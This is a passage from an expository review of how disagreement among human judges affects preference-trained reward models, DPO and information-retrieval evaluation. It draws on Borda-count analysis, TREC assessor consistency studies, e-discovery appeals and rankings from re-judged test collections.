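Whether A or B comes first depends on how common C is. Against an opponent drawn from A and B, A's chance of winning is 5 percentage points higher than B's (counting a reply's match with itself as a tie). Against C, B's chance is 45 points higher than A's. If C makes up a share c of the sampled replies, B comes first when 0.45c is greater than 0.05(1 − c), which means when c is above 10%. Below 10%, A comes first. Collecting more comparisons would not settle which reply comes first, because that depends on what the developers chose to compare.

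Paraphrases can have the same effect. Candidate replies usually come from a chatbot, which often gives the same answer in several wordings. If the data contained nine wordings of B, one A and one C, C's share would fall to one in eleven, and A would overtake B because there were more versions of B. Halpern and colleagues discuss a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide which replies count as close.

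In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) looked for this sensitivity in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as the alternatives, estimated how much each group of respondents favored each option, and calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the order in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of the questions where the order could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough to change it. In the other 80% of questions, the order held under any sampling distribution. They calculated these results from survey answers, without a reward model. Still, developers seldom consider this effect when they choose candidate replies.

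They also show that the problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model. With unlimited data, the higher a reply's Borda count, the more DPO increases its probability.

### Ratings and expected utility

Suppose the judges instead rate each reply from 0 to 10, and a model learns by least squares, minimizing the squared differences between its scores and the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that each score then converges to the reply's expected utility, its average value across judges. That average doesn't depend on the other replies, so deleting C would leave the scores of A and B unchanged.

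Here are two sets of ratings that fit the rankings in the example:

| | Case 1: the 55% | Case 1: the 45% | Case 1: average | Case 2: the 55% | Case 2: the 45% | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7.3 | 6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.9 | 5 | 10 | 7.25 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 4 | 9 | 6.25 |

In case 1, the people who like brevity feel strongly about it, and the average ratings rank the replies A, B, C. In case 2, the people who want detail feel strongly about it, and the average ratings rank the replies B, C, A. Every judge ranks the replies as before in both cases, so the comparisons are identical and a reward model learns B, A, C either way. In case 1, it learns this order even though the majority agrees with the average ratings on all three pairs.

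No training method can fix this using the comparisons alone, because the same data fit both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who always choose the reply they value more. The problem remains when judges waver more the less they care, which might seem to reveal how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons still cannot identify the order of the average scores when the chance of choosing a reply varies smoothly with its lead over the other reply.

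The Borda order does match the order of expected utility when hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each reply, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. Random slips of attention may roughly meet this condition. Opposite tastes in two groups of judges violate independence, because a judge who marks C down for its length will also tend to mark A up.

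People find it harder to rate a reply on a numerical scale than to choose between two replies, and one judge's 7 may be another's 9. An average rating is meaningful only if the judges use the scale in similar ways.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

The 70–30 split over the necklace replies could have come from slips or from firm differences in taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that many judges have no preference, and work out which mixtures fit a given split. Three very different populations would all choose A over B 55% of the time:

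| Population | Two judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly toward A and wavers | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| 55% firmly prefer A, 45% firmly prefer B | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% firmly prefer A, 90% have no preference and guess | 49.5% | 45% | 90% |

The three populations look the same in anonymous forced choices, but they call for different treatment. In the first, developers could reasonably average the labels. In the second, they might want the chatbot to adapt to the user. In the third, either reply would do for most people.

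Asking the same judge twice separates the first two populations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between how often two different judges disagree and how often one judge's repeated answers disagree measures lasting differences between judges. With a choice of A coded as +1 and B as −1, the gap is half the variance of the judges' average answers. In the second population, each judge's average is either +1 or −1 and the variance is 0.99, so the gap is 49.5 percentage points. Repeat questions hardly distinguish the first population from the third, but a "no preference" button does.

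This method assumes that judges answer afresh the second time, because a judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look firmer in their view than they are. The method also needs many labels. The simulations, which used artificial data built to match the theory, had 512 anonymous labels and up to 64 pairs of repeat labels for each comparison, while most real comparisons have only one label. A lasting difference between judges also may not be a difference in values, because two people who read the instructions differently will disagree in the same way each time.

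### What several labels from each judge would add

Having each judge answer two different questions can also reveal how the judges differ. Suppose half of the judges want short replies and half want long ones, equally strongly, and nothing but length matters to them. Every comparison then splits 50–50. A population split between formal and casual language would also produce a 50–50 split on every comparison, so single anonymous answers cannot distinguish the two populations. But if each judge makes two comparisons, the same people will choose the short reply both times, which shows that the judges disagree about length.

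Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this idea in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They represent each reply as a list of numerical features and each judge as a list of weights, so that a judge's utility for a reply is the weighted sum of its features. One comparison per judge is enough to identify the average weights, and therefore the reply with the highest average utility, but not how widely judges differ. Two comparisons per judge, or one graded comparison in which the judge says whether they strongly prefer one reply, are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

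The first part seems to contradict the proof that average utility cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues scale every judge's weights to the same overall size, which rules out one group caring more than another. They also assume that researchers can find a pair of replies that differ in any desired combination of features. Such pairs are not always available among real replies, and it is hard to know whether a judge's taste is a weighted sum. Their result is best read as showing how much information two linked answers could contain.

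Shirali and colleagues make weaker assumptions and get a weaker result. If they know which pairs of labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much judges disagree about a comparison and use that estimate to correct DPO. The corrected method gets closer to the average of the judges' scores but doesn't reach it.

If every type of judge labels every comparison, a preference model can learn the average of their scores using only the comparisons on which all the types agree. Suppose one type's scores favor A by two points and another's favor B by one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the first type chooses A are e² to 1, and the odds that the second type does are 1 to e. Multiplying these gives the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B, which are e to 1. The exponent, 1, is the sum of A's leads (2 − 1), or twice their average. This works because judges with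 weaker preferences more often choose the option they score lower, so the choices reflect how strong each preference is. If both types always chose the option they scored higher, they would never agree about A and B, and the method would have no labels to use for that pair.

Shirali and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, relabeled by three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average scores, while a model trained on unanimous labels did so for 93.9%. The simulation could ask the three types repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with people. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the average has to discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training a separate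 reward model for each type and averaging the scores would avoid discarding those comparisons, but developers would have to know the types.

### Is the Borda count a good compromise?

B is a sensible choice even if no judge holds the order B, A, C, because no judge ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors replies that are widely acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. It also suits the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is essentially the only rule awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking that can be calculated from pairwise vote shares.

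Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority verdict, which can unintentionally give them a different rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests and B wins one, so the model learns the ranking A, B, C. The 55% get exactly the ranking they want, while the other 45% see their least favorite reply ranked first.

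Critics of the Borda count say that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, so the model favors a length that nobody strongly prefers. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since a chatbot that must give everyone the same summary might do well to avoid extremes.

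Minorities with a lot at stake can lose badly because a judge's contribution to a reply's Borda count depends only on how many other replies that judge ranks below it, not on how strongly the judge prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users have well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The model learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them. Averaging ratings would protect those students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

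Halpern and colleagues also bound the worst-case loss in average utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how reliably they choose the reply they value more. For some populations, the best reply has about η times the average utility of the Borda winner, and this ratio never grows faster than η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning achieves that limit by training the chatbot to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons, varying its replies if necessary. These are worst-case bounds, so typical losses could be much smaller.

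Under the Borda count, judges can sometimes get the result they want by labeling dishonestly. The judges who like brevity want A to win, but B wins when they label honestly. If they all claimed to prefer the list (C) to the paragraph (B), B's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 55%. A would still win if only slightly more than 35% of all judges did this. Contract workers who see scattered comparisons could hardly coordinate this, but an online community whose votes trained a chatbot might, and their labels would look just like those of people who prefer lists.

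## Repeat judgments and instructions: is disagreement error or difference of opinion?

If a judge sees the same item twice and gives different answers, the judge has made a slip, changed standards or never had a settled view. Repeat judgments can miss other causes of disagreement, such as a misunderstanding of the task, because a judge who misunderstands it may give the same answer both times. Researchers have also had a third person review the items on which judges differ, and have changed the instructions to see whether judges agree more.

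### Judging the same document twice

TREC assessors were often retested by accident, judging nearly the same document twice because news agencies resend stories with small updates and websites have mirror copies. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for such pairs in eight years of TREC judgments. Among pairs in which the assessor accepted at least one copy, the assessor rejected the other 15% to 19% of the time, depending on the collection. In the largest web collection, where assessors could also choose "partially relevant", 24% of pairs got two different grades, mostly "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

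This count leaves out pairs in which the assessor rejected both copies, so the share of consistent pairs, 0.81 to 0.85, is the assessors' overlap with their own judgments. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) cites overlaps of only 0.42 to 0.49 between different assessors at the fourth TREC.

Suppose an assessor misses 10% of relevant documents at random. Out of 100 pairs of relevant duplicates, that assessor marks both copies relevant in 81 pairs, one copy in 18 and neither in 1, for an overlap of 81/99, or 0.82. Two assessors who shared one idea of relevance and made errors at this rate would also overlap by 0.82. Such errors can therefore explain why assessors contradict themselves, but not most of the disagreement between assessors. The comparison is rough, because the collections differ and assessors may have remembered the first copy.

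TREC's files also record the order in which assessors judged the documents. Sanderson and colleagues reasoned that random slips should be as common in pairs judged close together as in pairs judged far apart. But in one web collection, contradictory pairs were 455 documents apart on average, while consistent pairs were 207 apart. In another, the averages were 248 and 165. Sanderson's group concluded that assessors' idea of relevance shifts as they read. Scholer and colleagues ran a similar analysis and found a statistically significant difference in three of five groups of collections.

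Memory could produce the same pattern without any shift. An assessor who remembers the first copy will probably repeat the verdict, right or wrong, so nearby pairs will match. Scholer and colleagues found that when an assessor judged both copies the same way, a third, similar document was more likely to have appeared shortly before the second copy. That document could have reminded the assessor of the standard or just of the earlier answer.

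They also found that assessors were more likely to accept a copy of a document they had rejected if they had just marked another document relevant (8%, compared with 3% overall). A model can't learn this inertia from the text, because it depends on what the assessor had just read. A model usually can't learn a shifting standard either, unless the order of judging follows the content. It does in TREC's newswire collections, because document numbers group the articles by news source. If an assessor grew stricter while working through the list, the sources at the end would get fewer relevant labels, and a model could learn to score those sources lower.

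### Reviewing the disagreements in a lawsuit

In a civil lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. A senior lawyer decides what a request covers, and junior reviewers read the documents. TREC simulated this in 2009 with seven requests. Law students and contract attorneys coded about 49,000 documents, and participating teams could appeal any code to a senior lawyer, called the topic authority. Of the 2,976 appeals, 89% succeeded.

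Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, asked whether the overturned codes were matters of opinion or mistakes. One of them reread a sample of up to 50 overturned documents for each request and each direction of error, marking every document as clearly covered, clearly not covered or arguable. The topic authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable, although Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be matters of opinion. For a request about destroying documents, a reviewer had clearly made a mistake in rejecting an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am", while an email about where to store original guarantees was arguable.

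Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they were not independent of the TREC project, and Grossman had been one of the topic authorities. They also reread only documents on which an appeal had succeeded. They say that each stage of selection favored controversial documents, but the appeals may have favored clear-cut ones, since a team gains nothing from an appeal it expects to lose.

Scholer and colleagues object to treating the topic authority's judgments as the truth. They argue that comparing a reviewer with a topic authority still compares two people, and that the authority's own idea of relevance may change. Grossman and Cormack's data give this some support. After Cormack found ten of Grossman's rulings wrong or arguable, she reconsidered them without seeing the earlier codes. She reversed three, called two arguable and repeated five. These were the ten most doubtful rulings in her sample,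 so her overall reversal rate would presumably be much lower. Webber (2012) takes the opposite view in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, a talk on an experiment with one of the same requests. In Webber's view, disagreeing with the topic authority is an error by definition, because that lawyer has to certify the result to the court.

Even if nearly all the overturned codes were errors, they need not have been random. On a request about energy schedules and bids, the topic authority overturned 882 of the 1,631 codes that reviewers gave to mark a document as covered, but only 50 of the 4,289 they gave to mark one as not covered. Lapses of attention seem unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, so the reviewers probably read the request more broadly than the topic authority did. Grossman and Cormack's "human error" includes misreadings like this, and a model trained on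 the reviewers' labels would learn them.

### Do detailed instructions help?

If judges misread a request, a fuller explanation ought to bring them closer together. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, tested this with the request about destroying documents. Two final-year high school students judged some documents using only the one-sentence request and others using the topic authority's five pages of guidelines, which included examples. Later they reviewed some documents from each batch together. Webber's talk gives the kappas:

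| | One sentence | Five pages | One sentence, reviewed together | Five pages, reviewed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Student 1 and official labels | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Student 2 and official labels | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The guidelines made no significant difference. With them, one student agreed more with the official labels and the other agreed less. With about 234 documents for each set of instructions, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change in kappa of 0.23, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also covered only one request and two students.

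The joint review brought the students into almost perfect agreement with each other, but their agreement with the official labels stayed below 0.7. Webber suspects that one student moved toward the other's view. Anyone who had only the students' labels would see a kappa of 0.99 and conclude that the instructions were working very well.

Other evidence on written detail is weak. Some early TREC topics averaged 60 words, two or three times the length of later topics. Assessors contradicted themselves on 13% of duplicates for those early topics, slightly less than usual, but Scholer and colleagues considered the difference too small to attribute to length. Regular contact between judges may improve agreement more. Webber cites a study by Sormunen in which six master's students judged TREC documents over six months, with a trial round, corrections and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69, compared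 with 0.45 to 0.51 between assessors at the fourth TREC. But the joint review suggests that meetings can also produce agreement on the wrong reading.

### When several judges share a reading

Wakeling and colleagues collected searches from people who wanted the answers. These searches offer another way to tell slips from shared misreadings. For 16 searches, five secondary assessors judged the same 15 web pages as the searcher. They matched the searcher's judgment 79% of the time, with an overlap of 0.61.

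If each assessor had independently disagreed with the searcher on 21% of pages, a majority vote of the five would have matched the searcher on about 93%. The majority actually matched on 79%, no better than a typical individual assessor. On the other 21%, at least three of the five disagreed with the searcher. Some of these cases may be the searcher's own mistakes, which no vote could correct. But many of the assessors' disagreements with the searcher evidently fell on the same pages, and a model that could recognize those pages would learn the majority's answer rather than the searcher's.

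Interviews suggest that the assessors may have shared a difficulty, since many were unsure whether to read the description literally or broadly. When a search was for the release dates of two films, one assessor accepted a page without the dates because it still seemed useful to the searcher. Others wondered whether a blog could count as relevant. Agreement was higher for searches with a single answer (84%), such as the year the Vienna State Opera house was completed, than for open ones (75%), such as the causes of the 2008 recession. Wakeling and colleagues found no significant link between agreement and an assessor's knowledge of the topic or interest in it.

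Judges often cannot tell when they are wrong, either. Al Harbi (2016), in *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors*, had assessors rate their certainty and compared their labels with those of NIST's assessors. Uncertain judgments were less accurate on documents about which people usually agree, but on documents that divide people, accuracy was low regardless of certainty. In a separate think-aloud study, some assessors reached the right answer by misunderstanding the document.

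A document's text can help predict whether assessors will disagree about it. *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement* (Chandar, Webber and Carterette, 2013) tested this using the three sets of labels from the fourth TREC. Assessors were more likely to disagree about documents that shifted between subjects. Unexpectedly, they were also more likely to disagree about documents that scored as easier to read, perhaps because many of these were transcripts of speeches and debates, with short sentences and loose structure. The predictions were only modestly accurate. Sorting documents by the best single text feature gave an average precision (a measure of how near the top the disputed documents came) of 0.26, compared with 0.22 for a random order. Adding information about how highly search systems had ranked each document raised it to 0.36.

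Chandar and colleagues did not test which way the judges lean on such documents, though that determines whether a model trained on the labels would learn a bias.

### Asking for a preference again

People who collect preference labels seldom ask anyone the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten of its participants to compare replies to questions from their own chat histories, then to repeat the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Because the questions were their own, misreading someone else's request cannot explain the changes.

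Slips could produce 68% self-agreement. People with firm preferences who slip 20% of the time will give the same answer twice on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. So will people who have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and guess in the other 64%. A perfect model would match 80% of new labels from the people who slip, but only 68% from the people who mostly guess. Both calculations ignore ties, which participants could choose, so some of the changed answers may have gone from a slight preference to none.

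Judges repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones (74% versus 59%), as one would expect if slight preferences are partly guesses. But with only 75 comparisons, that difference could be chance. Even if the comparisons were all independent, the true overall repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because they came from only ten people.

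Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording may produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task or from not reading. A genuine preference stays much the same across occasions and wordings. The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research, where Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were close to random.

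Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these responses in PRISM, a large international dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified them as follows:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
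| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The neutral answer about West could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. But nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the cause mainly from the subject matter, so their finding that every contradiction about greetings and thanks was a non-attitude largely follows from their method. The 44 cases are all contradictions, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. For the wider set of similar items in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report a contradiction rate of 20% in one table and 55% in another.

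### Wording, and the 18.6% figure

The other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used is PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In two of those pairs, similar shares of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the effect on the average was very different. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. 22% of people changed their rating by that much, but the average moved by only one point because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. The other pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell by 15 points from one wording to the other. A model trained on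 these ratings would average out most of the variation on the app prompts, but it could learn to treat one reactor prompt as less harmful than the other. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the two requests really are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency across related prompts, not from repeat judgments. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A high ratio counted as inconsistent. People in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

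The ratio can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Suppose a theme has five prompts, ranging from an innocent question to a dangerous request. Someone who rates all five at 95 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who rates them 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95, according to how dangerous they are, looks inconsistent. Removing annotators who make such distinctions would make the labels harsher and probably less accurate. This bias in the ratio may also partly explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. In the appendix's simulated votes of five people, restricting the pool to more consistent annotators flips 17 prompts and restricting it to less consistent ones flips 11. The appendix gives no calculation for the 18.6% figure. The safest reading is that majority labels depend noticeably on whose ratings developers keep. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody knows yet whether this kind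 of filtering improves reward models.

The answer format can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three replies to a prompt instead of choosing the best one. Three people judged each prompt, and on 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of them. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. The 79% is close to what chance would produce, because participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would give about 80%. But a person who accepts two replies and has to choose one may choose almost arbitrarily, and another person's different choice would then look like a conflict of taste.

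### The judge who passes every check

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss judges who understand the criterion differently. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, and each can apply their own meaning consistently for years.

Suppose the designers use "helpful" to mean "practical". Judge B takes it to mean "informative", applies that reading without error, and agrees with the designers' choices on 75% of comparisons. Judge C understands what the designers mean but clicks the wrong reply 15% of the time.

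| | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 100% | 74.5% |
| Agrees with the designers | 75% | 85% |
| A model trained on enough of this judge's labels agrees with the designers | 75% | 100% |

A developer who filtered judges by their consistency would keep B and drop C. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose what a robot should do in a scene, uses a softer version of this filter. Every participant judges the same 20 scenes twice, and answers from more consistent participants get more weight in the combined result. This reduces the influence of people who guess, but it gives full weight to anyone who consistently misunderstands the task.

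Repeat questions are still worth the small amount of extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. On 20 repeated two-way comparisons, someone who clicks at random would match about 10 of their earlier answers, while a careful judge might match 18. That many repeats is enough to spot random clicking but too few to rank careful judges against each other.

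Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for people like judge B through interviews about how judges interpret the criteria, and through differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. Researchers using this method match people from different groups who give similar answers overall, then look for items that the groups answer differently. Either method could reveal that B takes "helpful" to mean "informative", but someone with authority over the concept would still have to say whether that is a mistake.

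## Re-judged test collections: why system rankings survive disagreement

Disagreement between judges ended the first recorded test of search systems, as Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. In the early 1950s, two organizations with rival methods of indexing technical reports each indexed the same 15,000 documents, ran the same 98 requests and judged the results separately. One group found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but few of them were the same documents. The groups then reviewed each other's finds, still agreed on only 30.9%, and abandoned the test.

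Later experimenters avoided such disagreements by having one judge decide which documents were relevant to each question, and TREC kept this practice. But a different judge's labels might have put a different search system first. To check, researchers have had new judges label the same documents and re-ranked the systems with the new labels.

### From Lesk and Salton to Burgin

Lesk and Salton ran an early experiment of this kind in 1968. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 library science abstracts. Each person judged which abstracts were relevant to their own queries, then did the same for six queries someone else had written. The abstracts chosen by the query writers and the second judges overlapped by only about 30%. Lesk and Salton scored three versions of a search engine using four sets of labels: the query writers' labels, the second judges' labels, the abstracts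 both accepted, and the abstracts either accepted. The three versions ranked in the same order with all four sets.

Three systems can finish in only six orders, so two unrelated sets of labels would produce the same order one time in six. Experiments with more systems gave stronger evidence. In 1970 Cleverdon, who had built the Cranfield collection of aeronautics papers, had three subject experts re-judge search results for 42 of its questions. The rankings of 19 indexing methods from the experts' labels correlated with the original ranking at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one engineer's labels with those of a group of 30 experts and found that seven ways of representing documents kept their order, with one exception.

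Burgin's 1992 experiment used 100 queries about cystic fibrosis and four sets of labels, from the queries' author, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Agreement between the sets was 40%. Averaged over all the queries, the choice of labels made little difference to how well six ways of representing documents performed, but there were many noticeable differences on individual queries. In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two search techniques on only seven queries. Which technique ranked higher depended on the labels, although the scores were close.

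### TREC-4 and TREC-6

Voorhees repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with the three sets of labels from the fourth TREC (TREC-4). For each topic, the secondary assessors judged up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had accepted and 200 that the primary assessor had rejected. Voorhees then ranked 33 sets of search results, called systems in the rest of this section, by mean average precision. A system's average precision on one topic is the precision down to each relevant document in its list, averaged over all the topic's relevant documents. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system puts them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The mean over all topics is the system's score.

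Three assessors judged each of 48 topics, so choosing one assessor per topic gives 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) possible full sets of labels. Voorhees ranked the systems using samples of these sets, and also using the documents that all the assessors accepted or that any of them accepted. The overlap among all three assessors was only 30%, yet NIST reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of labels. This means that about 3% of system pairs change order, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among 33 systems.

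For the sixth TREC, people at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics, independently of NIST. Their judgments had a 33% overlap with those of NIST's assessors, and Voorhees used both sets to rank 74 systems. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports that tau between system rankings ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across the two TRECs Voorhees studied.

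Voorhees also calculated a swap probability for each pair of systems. This is the share of the sampled label sets in which the system that usually loses wins instead. It is 0 if the same system always wins and 0.5 if each system wins half the time. Saracevic reports that swaps happened, but with relatively low probability.

Voorhees suggested treating two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9, and many researchers adopted this threshold. But tau also depends on which systems are compared. Sanderson (2010) points out in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that a wide spread of scores makes a high tau more likely, because changing the judge will rarely lift a very poor system above a very good one.

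### Averaging over topics

Burgin's contrast between single queries and averages points to the main reason rankings survive. Suppose system X leads system Y by 0.05. A new judge's labels will increase that lead on some topics and reduce it on others. Say these changes average zero, are independent from topic to topic, and have a standard deviation of 0.10. On a single topic, the change reverses a lead of 0.05 about 31% of the time. Over 50 topics, most of the changes cancel out, and the average lead typically shifts by only 0.10/√50, or about 0.014. Reversing a lead of 0.05 would take a shift three and a half times that size, which would happen about twice in 10,000 changes of judge. A lead of 0.01 would reverse 24% of the time, even over 50 topics.

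| Number of topics | Lead of 0.05 reverses | Lead of 0.01 reverses | Lead of 0.02 reverses if the new judge also costs X 0.03 per topic on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 46% | 54% |
| 7 | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 24% | 76% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The row for seven topics fits what Wallis and Thom found, since with so few queries and a small lead, changing the judge is about as likely to reverse the ranking as to preserve it. In the last column, the new judge's labels vary at random and also put X at a disadvantage on the average topic. Adding topics averages out the random variation but not the disadvantage, so the reversal becomes more certain. The theory of training on noisy labels gave the same result for models, where extra data cancels random errors but not a shared mistake about tariffs.

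Systems can keep their order even if all their scores change. A strict judge lowers every system's scores, and if the reductions are similar, the gaps between them barely change. For this reason, NIST's *Evaluation*, a set of slides about a European counterpart to TREC, treats comparisons between systems as meaningful but not the scores themselves.

Lesk and Salton also attributed the stable rankings to the fact that judges in their data disagreed mostly about documents the search engine had ranked low, while most measures of search quality depend mainly on the top documents. The top documents were easier to judge because they tended to resemble the query most closely. Sanderson notes that two later studies of TREC data also found higher agreement on top-ranked documents.

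Stable rankings also require each topic's score to rest on more than one or two judgments. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees (2001) had three assessors choose the best web page for each of 50 topics. The assessors agreed on only 34% of their choices, and systems' scores for finding the best page varied widely depending on which assessor had chosen it. When a topic's score depends on a single page, choosing a different page can change the whole score. Measures that count every relevant page and give more credit for the best ones were more stable.

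TREC's question-answering tests are closer to what chatbots do. *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, Voorhees's lecture on several decades of such tests, describes how NIST graded answers to "What is a golden parachute?" An assessor listed the points a good answer might make, such as that a golden parachute pays executives who lose their jobs and that the payment can incur a special tax, then looked for those points in each system's answer. When different assessors graded the answers, their rankings of the systems correlated with a tau of 0.848. To keep the error rate below 5%, one system had to lead another by more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. Simple factual questions gave steadier rankings, with taus above 0.9, but assessors still disagreed on half of the responses that at least one of them had not marked wrong, often about whether an answer was exact enough.

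### Judges who lean the same way

The last column of the table describes a judge whose differences from the official judge favor one kind of system. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Soboroff and colleagues (2008) looked for such differences by comparing three classes of judge. Gold judges were experts in the search task who had written the topics. Silver judges were experts who had not written the topics. Bronze judges were neither experts nor topic authors, but people taking part in that year's TREC, who were presumably motivated but did not know the subject.

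Gold, silver and bronze judges had low agreement with one another on individual documents. For 33 topics and two measures, Palotti and colleagues report taus of 0.96 and 0.94 between the system rankings from gold and silver labels, so about 2% to 3% of pairs of systems changed order. Between gold and bronze, tau fell to 0.73 and 0.66, so 14% to 17% of pairs changed order. Low agreement alone therefore does not predict whether a ranking will hold. The bronze judges' disagreements with the gold judges must have favored some systems over others, as one might expect if people who don't know a subject accept documents that merely contain the right words.

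Palotti and colleagues found a similar split in a collection of health searches. The query writers looked at pictures or videos of a condition and typed what a worried person might type, such as "dry red and scaly feet in children" for ringworm. Five medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, made the official labels. Other medical students judged pages without pay as a class exercise, and so did volunteers with no medical training.

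When Palotti and colleagues switched assessors among the paid students, tau was between 0.90 and 0.96. But this was an easy test, because only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid assessor and the labels for the others stayed the same. When they compared groups, they used new labels for 44 queries. Tau fell to 0.64–0.81 for the unpaid students and 0.67–0.75 for the volunteers, depending on the measure.

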